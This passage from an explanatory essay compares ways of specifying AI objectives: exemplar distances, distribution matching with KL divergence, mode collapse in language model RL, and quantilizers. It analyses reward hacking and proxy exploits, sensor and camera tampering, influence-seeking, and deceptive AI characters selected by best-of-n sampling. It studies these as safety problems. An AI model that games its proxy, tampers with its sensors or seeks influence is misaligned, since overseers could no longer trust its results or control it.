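Tian and colleagues found a fix that didn't change the exemplar or the world model. A small extra network estimates from the predicted states how much movement would be needed to get from each state to the next. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that movement. After 30 rounds, success on Wall was 76 percent instead of 39. The planner could in principle learn to exploit the extra network too, but it didn't do so enough to cancel the gain. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) also treats a small predicted distance as insufficient evidence that a plan will work, and adds a second comparison, with a numerical description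 of the intended final state.

### Which features count

Even with perfect predictions, a distance measure can be too coarse to capture the features that decide success. Hara and Suzuki (2026) studied a simulated robot that stacks cubes in *Supervise What Decides Success*. A trial succeeds if the cube is within 4 centimetres of its position in the goal picture and the robot's hand is within 2 centimetres of its position there. The planner compares only compressed summaries of the pictures. When they tried to read the hand's position from a summary, the typical error was 3.2 centimetres, more than the 2 centimetres the task allows. A success and a near miss could therefore look equally close to the goal.

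They retrained the world model so that its summaries also recorded chosen positions accurately, without changing the planner's distance formula. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed for two world models that started at 30 and 32 percent.

| Positions recorded | Model trained from scratch | Model using a pretrained image network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand only | −1.3 | +7.1 |
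| Cube only | −0.4 | −7.7 |
| Both | +5.1 | +4.2 |

Recording both positions helped both models. Recording only one position changed the results of the model trained from scratch too little to distinguish from chance, but recording only the cube's position made the other model clearly worse. In another task, inserting a pod into a coffee machine, recording only the pod's position helped, but recording both positions did not. Hara and Suzuki trained only one model for most conditions, so some of these differences may not recur.

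They knew which positions to record because they had already written a test of success for each task. Designers without such a test must still decide which features matter, which is the judgement they hoped to avoid by supplying an exemplar. An exemplar contains the features that designers forgot, but those features affect the result only if the distance measure gives them some weight.

### In what description of the world?

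How close two outcomes are can depend on how they are described. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) used a simulated ball that had to reach a goal, sometimes through a doorway into another room. The planner compared pictures using a general-purpose image network. The ball tended to get stuck on the other side of the wall from the goal, because moving towards the doorway would at first have made the picture look less like the goal.

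Mylonas and Spyropoulos used the ball's journeys to correct the distance measure. They began with starting points near the goal, where the original measure worked well. Whenever the ball reached the goal, they adjusted the measure so that pictures from late in the journey counted as closer to it than pictures from early on. They then moved the starting points further out and repeated this. In 50 test cases, the success rate rose from 54 to 98 percent. When the ball started in the other room, successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25.

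The new measure reflects how much work remains to reach the exemplar. This helps a system choose how to get there, but can mislead it about where to stop. For example, a bridge with one section missing is close to finished by this measure, but nobody can cross it.

Philosophers discovered a more general problem while asking how close a false theory can be to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example by David Miller. Suppose the exemplar is a hot, rainy, windy day, and we measure distance by counting mismatches. We can also call a day "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The table shows the number of mismatches in each vocabulary.

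| Day | Mismatches in hot, rainy, windy | The same day in the new words | Mismatches in hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The days are the same, but the order of the three cold ones has reversed. Logic alone doesn't favour either vocabulary. The new words may look like artificial compounds of the old ones, but someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "either hot and Minnesotan or neither".

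One reply is that only some features are real divisions in nature. We would then have to find out which ones, perhaps by asking which of them enter into causes and effects. Another reply is that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities, because a possibility's identity depends partly on which others lie next to it. According to the encyclopedia, a drawback of this reply is that people using different vocabularies could no longer compare their results.

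Designers can avoid this problem more easily than philosophers of science, because they want closeness to what they value rather than to the truth. If they care about rain and not about whether a day is Minnesotan, they can choose the first vocabulary for that reason. This works only if they choose the description themselves, and a trained network develops its own. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, an essay proposing to locate a person's values inside an AI system's world model, lists as one risk that the system could divide up the world very differently from us, which might lead it to attribute strange goals to people.

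In Miller's example, the exemplar has no mismatches in either vocabulary, so redescription changes only the order of the near misses. If the system can reproduce the exemplar exactly, the choice of vocabulary makes no difference.

### When the exemplar is out of reach

The same is true of how much weight each feature gets. If the exemplar in the two-feature world is (3, 3), which the budget allows, the nearest state is (3, 3) as long as both features have some weight. But suppose the designers don't know the budget and choose (5, 5), which would need 64 units instead of 20. The system then has to choose a different state, and which one is nearest to the exemplar depends on the weights.

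The figures below are an illustration. The distance is the squared error in happiness, multiplied by a weight, plus the squared error in beauty.

| Weight on happiness | Nearest possible state | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.6 |
| 4 | (3.77, 2.68) | 6.4 |
| 10 | (3.97, 2.12) | 6.1 |
| 100 | (4.23, 0.23) | 4.5 |

With equal weights, the system finds the best possible state. A weight of 4 makes the result only slightly worse. A weight of 100 makes it almost as bad as maximising happiness alone, even though the exemplar includes plenty of beauty and the measure counts beauty.

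Designers can unintentionally give a feature a weight of 100 through their choice of units. If they record happiness in tenths of a unit and beauty in whole units, every error in happiness is recorded as a number ten times larger, and its square is a hundred times larger. Learned distance measures contain thousands of such scales that nobody chose.

An unreachable exemplar also removes the protection against overshooting. If the designers compare only happiness and set the exemplar at x = 5, more happiness always brings the outcome closer to it, so the system chooses (4.25, 0), as a maximiser would.

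A more complete exemplar leaves out fewer of the things people care about, but it is also less likely to be attainable in every detail. Marklund and colleagues make this point about complete records of the future, almost none of which a system could bring about exactly. Given a detailed exemplar, a system will therefore nearly always be choosing among outcomes that only approximate it, and its choice will depend on the weights and the description. A designer could instead supply an exemplar that is easy to reach, but an unambitious target has its own drawbacks.

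### Outcomes better than the exemplar

Suppose the exemplar in the two-feature world is (3, 3), with a true value of 6. The state (3.32, 3.32) is better on both features, but it is some distance from the exemplar, so a system that minimises distance will reject it.

The loss is greater when nobody has imagined the better outcome. In the 1940s, a health official might have pictured a good future as a hospital with an iron lung for every polio patient. A world where a vaccine had emptied the ward would have been far from that picture. If the official had described the goal more abstractly, as people breathing without difficulty, the vaccine would have counted as a success. But the comparison would have covered only breathing, leaving the other details of a good hospital unprotected.

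This problem arises in goal programming, a method for decisions with several criteria that looks for the available option closest to a set of target levels. If the targets are too low, it can select an option even when another is better on every criterion. *On Goal Programming Formulations of the Reference Point Method* (Ogryczak, 2001) compares goal programming with the reference point method, a later method that also starts from a target point. The reference point method is interactive, so decision-makers can change a target after seeing what it leads to.

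The reference point method also replaces the distance with a rule that keeps rewarding improvement beyond the target. Wierzbicki's *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* presents such rules as an alternative to weighting the criteria. A simple version picks the outcome whose worst feature, measured relative to its target, is as high as possible. In the two-feature world, with both features on the same scale, it selects (3.32, 3.32) whether the target is (3, 3) or (5, 5).

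This rule applies only when more of each feature is better, which is not true of forks on a table. It also brings back the pressure that the exemplar had removed. If the designers include only happiness, with a target of 3, the system no longer stops at 3 but continues to (4.25, 0). So a rule that allows unforeseen improvements gives less protection to whatever the designers forgot.

### What do generated faces show?

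All these difficulties would matter less if an AI system could learn from examples what people value, including the weights and the description. People have long disputed whether it can, using human faces as the test case.

In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile. If someone wrote down everything people value but left out boredom, the ideal future by that list might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Grace thinks a person listing human values from memory leaves out boredom in the same way that a child drawing a face from memory leaves out the nose. She suggests that a system that learned values as well as today's systems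 learn faces might act on them better than she does.

Critics answered that generating faces is an easier task, because a generator produces typical faces, whereas a system that optimises searches for whatever scores highest. They said that searching for the image a face recogniser rates most face-like doesn't produce a human face. Similarly, a machine that writes typical essays is little help to someone who wants an outstanding one. That person needs a way of judging essays that stays accurate even when a system searches hard for high scores.

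Grace's defenders replied that nobody uses face generators like that. Setting a generator's random inputs to zero produces its single most probable face, which looks ordinary. People don't seem to search for whatever most strongly triggers their own concepts either. Someone who wants a friend doesn't look for the person who would most strongly trigger their concept of friendship.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a learned measure to be nearly right. Suppose its score for every outcome is within 0.1 of the true value. The outcome it ranks highest is then at most 0.2 worse than the best one, because the measure may overrate its top choice by up to 0.1 and underrate the best outcome by up to 0.1. If all errors are like this, Grace is right that small differences do little harm. The critics expect the measure to be accurate in ordinary cases but badly wrong in a few, such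 as when a system has tampered with the sensors to make everything appear fine. Its average error could be tiny, but a strong search would select those few cases. Critics also point out that people are excellent at judging faces but much worse at judging whether a plan will turn out well, so the examples themselves may contain mistakes.

Experiments on image recognisers support both sides. Tian and colleagues optimised a mosaic of coloured blocks until a recogniser labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, found that the result depends on how the search proceeds. They used CLIP, a family of models that score how well an image matches a written description. When they adjusted the pixels directly, they got patterns that looked like noise. When they instead built each image as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up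 to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together while shifting the image slightly and adding random noise, they got recognisable volcanoes and street scenes, although nobody had trained the models to produce pictures.

The recognisers had therefore learned far more about volcanoes than one would guess from the noise patterns, which supports Grace's argument. But a noise pattern can match a description almost perfectly, so the score can't distinguish it from a real picture. Fort and Whitaker had to restrict the search using the fact that natural images have structure at every scale. Nobody has a comparable rule for telling a good future from one that merely scores well.

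Some of Grace's defenders propose combining the two abilities, with a generator that produces plausible outcomes and a judge that steers it towards good ones. The critics accept that this prevents the worst results but say it gives up quality to keep outcomes typical. They predict that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would struggle to produce a convincing face, however good the judge. The defenders answer that a system can retrain on its own results and gradually learn to produce things unlike its first examples, as people do when they plan for unfamiliar futures.

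## Should a system match a range of outcomes instead of seeking the best one?

An image generator produces a different face each time because its makers trained it to reproduce the variety in a set of photographs, not to find the best face. Distribution matching applies the same idea to systems that act. The designers supply a target distribution of outcomes, and the system acts so that it expects each outcome to occur about as often as it does in the target. VICE did something similar with pictures by training the robot until a classifier couldn't tell the robot's states from the exemplars.

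Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, compare matching a range of outcomes with ordinary maximising. Their agent has a "desire distribution" over its future observations. It can choose actions that make its observations as desirable as possible on average, which amounts to maximising reward, or actions that make the distribution of its expected observations match the desire distribution. In a simulation where the desire distribution had two peaks, the maximising agent put all its probability into a very sharp spike at the highest point, while the matching agent reproduced both peaks almost exactly.

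### From scores to probabilities

Designers who already have a reward function can turn it into a target distribution with the formula

p(o) ∝ exp(r(o)/τ)

Here r(o) is the score of outcome o, and p(o) is how probable the outcome should be. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing each result by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature, τ, is a positive number that sets how much a difference in score matters. At a high temperature, all outcomes are almost equally probable. As the temperature falls towards 0, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring outcome, so matching the distribution becomes the same as maximising the score.

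Suppose a system can bring about 21 outcomes. Twenty are good and score 0.9 each, and one is a harmful exploit that scores 1.0 by mistake. A maximiser always picks the exploit. For a matcher with τ = 0.1, the exploit is e^(0.1/0.1) ≈ 2.7 times as probable as each good outcome, so the system picks it about 12 percent of the time. That share is about 5 percent at τ = 1 and 88 percent at τ = 0.02.

The highest temperature looks safest only because this example has no useless outcomes. The table shows what happens if there are also 1,000 outcomes that score 0.

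| Temperature | Exploit | Good outcomes | Useless outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 4.7% | 95.1% |
| 0.1 | 11.9% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 88.1% | 11.9% | almost 0% |

With a million useless outcomes, the system would pick one of them about 84 percent of the time even at τ = 0.1. The temperature has to be low enough to exclude useless outcomes but high enough to tolerate mistakes in the scores, and sometimes no temperature does both.

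The protection also disappears if the scoring mistake is large. If the exploit scores 3.0 and τ is 0.1, it is e^21, or about 1.3 billion, times as probable as any one good outcome, so the system picks it practically every time. In general, an exploit becomes as probable as n equally good outcomes combined when it outscores them by τ × ln(n), which is only 0.3 here. Matching therefore helps when a proxy is slightly wrong in many places, but not when its errors have a heavy tail.

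Making an outcome's probability proportional to its score, rather than to an exponential of the score, limits the damage from large mistakes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a training method that does this. If an exploit scores 3.0 and twenty good outcomes score 0.9 each, the exploit has a probability of 3/21, or about 14 percent. The drawback is that mediocre outcomes count for more. Adding a thousand outcomes that score 0.1 each would give that group about 83 percent of the probability.

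Both formulas depend on what counts as one outcome. If the exploit can happen in twenty slightly different ways, each scoring 1.0, and the designers list each as a separate outcome, its total probability at τ = 0.1 rises from 12 to 73 percent. A distance measure has the same weakness because it also depends on how the designers describe the world.

### Two directions of comparison

The KL divergence can compare the policy and the target in either order. Reverse KL averages over the outcomes the policy produces, as in the CoastRunners calculation, and forward KL averages over the outcomes in the target. The choice matters when the system can't match the target exactly.

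In this invented example, a robot should put half its books on the left shelf and half on the right, and drop no more than 1 percent. It isn't skilful enough to meet these targets, and can learn only one of two policies.

| | Left shelf | Right shelf | Dropped | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly left | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
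| Both shelves | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Reverse KL heavily penalises a policy for producing outcomes that are rare under the target, such as dropped books, so it favours the policy that neglects the right shelf. Forward KL heavily penalises a policy for missing outcomes that are common under the target, so it favours the policy that uses both shelves, even though the robot then drops thirty times as many books as it should. Researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" (a mode is a peak of a distribution) and forward KL "mass-covering".

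A system trained with forward KL may produce too many bad outcomes in order to cover all the good ones, while one trained with reverse KL may settle on a few outcomes, possibly the wrong ones. If the system must commit to a single outcome, reverse KL selects the one with the highest target probability, which in the first example is the exploit. The protection therefore depends on the system being able to vary what it does.

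### Is matching another kind of maximising?

Let q be the distribution of outcomes that a policy produces. Putting the formula for the target into the reverse KL divergence and multiplying by τ gives

τ × KL(q ‖ p) = constant − (average reward + τ × entropy of q)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and ln(n) when n outcomes are equally likely. The constant doesn't depend on the policy, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the reward plus an entropy bonus.

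In the original example, with the exploit at 1.0 and τ = 0.1, always picking the exploit earns 1.0 and no bonus. Choosing evenly among the good outcomes earns 0.9 plus a bonus of 0.3, for a total of 1.20. Matching the target exactly earns slightly more, 1.21.

Matching in reverse KL therefore still maximises a single, fixed number, but that number is assigned to a whole distribution rather than to each outcome. Choosing between two outcomes at random never helps a system that maximises average reward, but it can help one that matches a distribution. Scoring whole distributions can also express goals that scoring individual outcomes can't, such as that half of a collection of biographies should be about women, which no single biography can satisfy or violate.

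In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) extend the idea to almost everything an agent does. In their framework, an agent brings the actual distribution of its sensory inputs and internal representations closer to a target distribution. It can do this by perceiving, which adjusts its representations to fit its inputs, or by acting, which changes the inputs. The target represents both the agent's model of the world and its preferences. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments.

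Ordinary reward maximisation also fits the framework. If the target is exp(r) multiplied by the agent's actual distribution, the entropy term cancels and only the average reward is left. Hafner and colleagues point out that the KL divergence can trivially describe any system that has settled into stable behaviour, by taking that behaviour as the target. Calling a system a matcher therefore gives no information about its safety unless we know the target.

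The framework also distinguishes variety in outcomes, which provides the protection in the example, from variety in actions. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, a common method, builds the environment's own behaviour into the target, so its bonus applies only to varied actions. With that bonus, the CoastRunners boat could steer round the lagoon in many slightly different ways and still never finish the race.

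Seeking varied outcomes has its own side effects. Millidge and colleagues show that it leads an agent to gather information about hidden features of the world. In Hafner and colleagues' framework, an agent whose target links its actions to their results also seeks "empowerment", or influence over its future inputs. Both behaviours can help an agent learn, but people may not want a powerful system to seek influence. If the target covers only sensory inputs, the agent could also match it by tampering with a camera.

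### Target distributions for language models

Language models suit this approach because they already assign a probability to every possible text. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that a model trained on reward alone ends up producing very few distinct texts. They recommend choosing the target distribution separately from finding a model that approximates it.

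Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, study both tasks. They build each target by multiplying the probability that a base model gives a text by a factor that depends on the preference:

- For a rule, such as never using a swear word, the factor is 1 if the text obeys it and 0 if not.
- For a score, the factor is exp(r/τ).
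- For a proportion, such as half of all biographies being about women, they adjust the factor until the proportion comes out right.

Including the base model solves the problem of the million useless outcomes. Almost all possible strings of words are nonsense, but the base model already gives them very low probability. Including it also keeps the system close to a base policy.

Go and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, using four measures of divergence between the model's distribution and a target distribution: forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen-Shannon. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and Jensen-Shannon compares each distribution with the average of the two. All four are f-divergences, which average some function of the ratio between two probabilities. During training, the model writes a text and receives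 a reward based on the ratio between the text's target probability and its current one, so it learns to write texts more often when their probability is below the target.

In one experiment the target favoured positive sentiment, with τ = 0.1. Training with reverse KL gave the most positive texts, but they were the least varied and far from what the base model would have written. Training with the other three measures brought the model closer to the target, as judged by every measure except reverse KL.

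Another experiment required texts to contain a particular word. The words ranged from "amazing", which the base model used in one text in a thousand, to "Wikileaks", which it used in about eight in a million. Training with forward KL worked worst, even when the researchers judged the results by forward KL, so the measure that best describes what designers want isn't always the best one to train on. The researchers suspect that noise caused the poor results, because a rare text that the target strongly favours can receive a very large reward and disrupt training.

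The tests of proportions had mixed results. Before training, the model's sentences scored 0.385 for how favourably they portrayed Muslims and 0.568 for how favourably they portrayed Christians. Go and colleagues set the score for Christians as the target. Training raised the ratio of the Muslim score to the Christian score from 0.68 to 0.80, which was a considerable improvement but still short of equality.

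Across the tasks, reverse KL met the stated preference best but produced the least variety, while forward KL produced the most variety but met the preference least well. The Jensen-Shannon divergence balanced the two well in every experiment. On the sentiment task, the methods ranked in the same order as the models grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which is still very small by today's standards.

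More recent work also asks designers to state the proportions they want. *MaD-RL* (2026), from Meta, trains models to match a chosen distribution over categories of output, for uses such as generating data or meeting fairness requirements. It reports that an entropy bonus can only push towards a uniform distribution, and only in the choice of individual tokens (pieces of words). *Sample What You Say* (2026) similarly argues that methods for restoring variety can't replace a stated target. If designers want a 70–30 split, a push towards variety will move the model towards 50–50.

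### Why do models settle on a few answers?

Much of the current interest in matching comes from a problem in training models to reason. Developers reward a model when an automatic checker marks its answer correct. The model becomes more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but its attempts become so similar that over hundreds of tries it can solve fewer problems than it could before training.

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute mode collapse to reverse KL, which standard methods implicitly minimise. Minimising forward KL would require samples from the target distribution, which can be impossible to find. There are about 10^18 possible routes through 20 cities, for example. Their method instead takes a small group of answers the model has just produced, calculates how probable each should be relative to the others, and penalises the model for deviating from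 those probabilities. On a set of hard optimisation problems, it achieved a quality score of 43.9 percent, compared with 40.1 percent for GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. But it can't encourage a good answer that the model never produces.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the lack of variety often comes from the target. Suppose two right answers earn the same reward, but the base model gives one a hundred times as often as the other. The usual target is the base probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the temperature, so the ratio stays at 100 to 1 at any temperature. If the rewards instead differ by 0.1 and τ is 0.01, the target multiplies the ratio by about 22,000 in favour of the answer with the higher reward. A model that matched such a target perfectly would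 still give almost no variety. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore propose a target with several peaks.

Switching to a forward KL penalty doesn't remove this problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the favoured strategy still takes over when its reward advantage is large compared with the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base policy picks evenly among the 21 outcomes, the exploit scores 3.0 and the penalty strength is 0.1. The good outcomes then keep about 4.5 percent of the probability, far more than under the exponential formula, but the system still picks the exploit about 95 percent of the time.

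A model can also collapse because it isn't flexible enough to match a good target. The natural target for right-or-wrong tasks is the base model with its wrong answers removed, and lowering τ brings the usual target closer to that ideal. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) compares two imperfect policies in an example with three right answers. One is right 93 percent of the time and gives the right answers in nearly the ideal proportions. The other is right 98 percent of the time but gives the same answer in 88 percent of cases. Once τ falls below about 0.06, the training objective favours the repetitive policy, so moving the target closer to the ideal can make the trained model less varied.

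Random noise adds to the effect. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note that pre-training matches a fixed collection of text, while the target in reinforcement learning changes with the model. Suppose a model gives two right answers equally often, and each round of training refits it to ten of its own answers. If one answer happens to appear more often, it becomes more probable in the next round. The chance that two of the model's answers differ falls by a tenth per round on average, until only one answer remains. Huang and colleagues prove a more general version of this decline under certain conditions.

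Two experiments suggest that the choice of target matters at least as much as the direction of KL. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reverse KL with an explicit target and a temperature of about 0.067. Their 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.3 for PPO, another standard method, and 38.3 for GRPO. Its solutions were nearly twice as varied as PPO's, as judged by another model, though PPO did better on two of the six tests. This result would be hard to explain if reverse KL alone caused collapse.

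Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained models towards the same target using measures that ranged from forward to reverse KL. The models wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Models trained near reverse KL were the most likely to prove a theorem in one attempt, while those trained near forward KL proved the most theorems when given 256 attempts at each.

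Studies that use KL to penalise a model for drifting from the original disagree about which direction is better. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that models trained with reverse KL could still solve only about 85 percent of the problems outside their training area that they had solved before training, and it recommends forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better mathematics results with reverse KL, probably because forward KL kept the answers too random.

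These gains in accuracy and variety are only indirect evidence about safety. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) links the search for the highest reward to both reward hacking and lost variety. But a right-or-wrong checker that accepts a cheating answer rewards it as much as an honest one. If the base model already cheats often, matching preserves any cheating that the checker accepts.

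### The price of matching

A matcher deliberately does things it rates as second best. Millidge and colleagues compare this to a habit psychologists have observed. If one option wins 90 percent of the time and another wins 10 percent, people often choose the second about a tenth of the time. They then win 82 percent of the time, instead of the 90 percent they could win by always choosing the first. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration may be worth the lost wins where the odds change, but it has no such benefit for a surgeon's robot that already knows the best procedure.

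The system also chooses bad outcomes some of the time unless the target rules them out. A 12 percent chance of an exploit is much better than certainty, but over ten independent decisions the chance of at least one exploit is about 72 percent. If the harm is irreversible, a 12 percent chance would be unacceptable even for a single decision.

Designers could give catastrophes a target probability of zero if they could reliably recognise them. But language models give every text some probability, so reverse KL would be infinite and therefore unusable. Forward KL remains usable but penalises catastrophes too little. A policy that produces forbidden outcomes 1 percent of the time, and keeps the permitted ones in the right proportions, has a forward KL of only about 0.01, however harmful the forbidden outcomes are.

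The designers must also decide how probable each permitted outcome should be. Go and colleagues could simply decide that half of the biographies should have more female than male pronouns. It is much harder to say how often an electricity company should accept a short power cut to avoid postponing a repair. The exponential formula sets these probabilities automatically, but they depend on the exact scores. At τ = 0.1, an outcome that scores 0.23 lower than another is one tenth as probable.

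A maximiser needs less precision, because doubling every score doesn't change its choice. For a matcher, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the temperature. In the original example at τ = 0.1, doubling them would raise the chance of the exploit from 12 to 27 percent.

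## Can trusted conduct serve as the standard?

People who can't list everything they want from a task can often name someone they would trust to do it. Designers can therefore choose a base policy, such as imitating experienced staff, and limit how far a system may depart from it to raise its proxy score. They compare the system's conduct with the base policy's, so they don't need an example of a good outcome or a target distribution over outcomes.

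The AI researcher Jessica Taylor worked out a simple version in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). A quantilizer chooses an action in three steps:

1. It considers the actions the base policy might take, and how likely each one is.
2. It ranks them by proxy score.
3. It keeps the top fraction, q, and picks one of those at random, with the likelier actions more likely to come up.

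If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base policy. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions the base policy might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system for curing cancer. A maximiser with a poor proxy might increase the rate of some other fatal illness, because that would reduce cancer rates. Doctors would almost never do this, so a quantilizer based on their conduct is also unlikely to.

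### A limit on expected harm

Suppose the base policy chooses among 10,000 equally likely actions. One of them is disastrous and, because of a mistake in the proxy, has the highest score. A maximiser takes it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring actions, so it takes the disastrous one 1 percent of the time.

The same reasoning gives a general guarantee. Under the base policy, the actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q. The quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1, and gives every other action a probability of 0. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability multiplied by its harm, so if no action has a negative harm,

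expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base policy

The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful. They only need to believe that the base policy does little harm on average.

The table continues the example, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. It gives the average proxy score in standard deviations above the base policy's average.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of disaster | Average proxy score |
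|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 3.4 |
| 0.0001 (maximiser) | 100% | 3.9 |

Each row has ten times the risk of the one above, but the score improves by less each time. Most of the benefit comes early, while the risk is still low.

No other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind than quantilization, as Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. If a system made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, that action might account for all the harm. Within this limit, a quantilizer also gets the highest possible proxy score, because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows. Carey warns against the common alternative of scoring each action by the proxy minus a penalty for being unusual, then taking the best one. Such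 a system always takes the same action, however rarely the base policy would take it.

Designers can also work backwards from the risk they are willing to accept. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, supposes that the proxy overrates the base policy's actions by at most c on average. A quantilizer's choice is then overrated by at most c/q on average. If c is £10 and the designers can accept an average error of £500, they can set q to 0.02.

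### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on hidden effects never being beneficial. Suppose half of the base policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10, so the average net harm is 0. If the harmful actions score highest on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes only those. Its average harm is then 10, although the guaranteed limit, ten times the base policy's average, is 0.

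Carey works out the guarantees under other assumptions. If the hidden benefits have a limit, the guarantee is weaker but still holds. If hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If only the costs have a limit, either imitating or maximising has a better guarantee than a quantilizer between the two.

Repeated choices are another weakness. Over 100 independent decisions, a 1 percent risk of disaster per decision becomes a 63 percent risk, compared with 1 percent for the base policy in the example. The problem is worse if harm requires a series of actions. Suppose a human trader sells heavily on 1 percent of days, chosen independently, and the market crashes only if this happens five days in a row. For the human, the chance of this in any given five days is one in ten billion. If heavy selling has the highest proxy score, a quantilizer that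 chooses afresh each day with q = 0.01 sells heavily every day and is certain to cause the crash.

The designers could instead have the system rank complete five-day plans. With q = 0.01, the chance of a crash would then be at most one in a hundred million. But picking from the best 1 percent of plans is much less selective than picking from the best 1 percent of actions on each of five days, so the trader would earn less.

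The guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. If the base policy causes a disaster once in 100 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause one every time. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted base policy would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. It also warns that designers will be tempted to keep lowering q, because performance seems to improve until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the example, a system with q = 0.001 would get excellent results nine times out of ten.

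A quantilizer might also build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI expects a quantilizer to avoid this if handing decisions to a maximiser would be bizarre under its base policy. *Embedded Agency* expresses less confidence, because a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own method when it improves itself or builds another agent. Much depends on whose conduct it copies. Programmers routinely write software that maximises something, so building a maximiser might be quite ordinary for a quantilizer based on them.

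### Quantilizers in practice

A base policy could come from a generative model, such as a language model trained on text written by people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking the model how a good person would carry out the task, drawing several answers and keeping the one that scores best. If the system draws n answers, no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was in a single draw. For example, WebGPT picked the best of 64 answers, which could have multiplied the expected harm by at most 64.

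However, the model may answer as someone who only thinks they are good. The more answers the system draws, the more often it will come across rare characters, such as an extraordinarily capable biologist or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. If the deceptive AI's answer looks best, the system will choose it. Selection also takes a lot of computing. Keeping the best of 1,024 answers takes 1,024 times as much as producing one, but is equivalent to halving the set of candidates only ten times. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its generative model to the extent that it is more powerful.

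A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't built on a generative model, rather than to make generative models safer. The commenter was referring to tasks where the model is trustworthy and mild selection is enough, and also suggested training a second model on the selected answers to reduce computation. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a contributor liked the idea of quantilizers but said that how to train one was an open problem.

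Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three games with misleading proxies. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills had to reach a finishing line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, the one-legged robot had to move forward and stay upright, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward.
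- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, although the designer didn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

The maximisers exploited all three proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot fell over and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in every game, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation.

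Video Pinball was the only game that met the conditions of the theorem, so the guarantee didn't predict where quantilizers would be most useful. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and a network that learns from a sample of demonstrations only approximates one. Strict selection also leaves fewer demonstrations to learn from. The best 1 percent of Hopper's 3,835 demonstrations is 38, while 1 percent of Video Pinball's 380 would be about 4.

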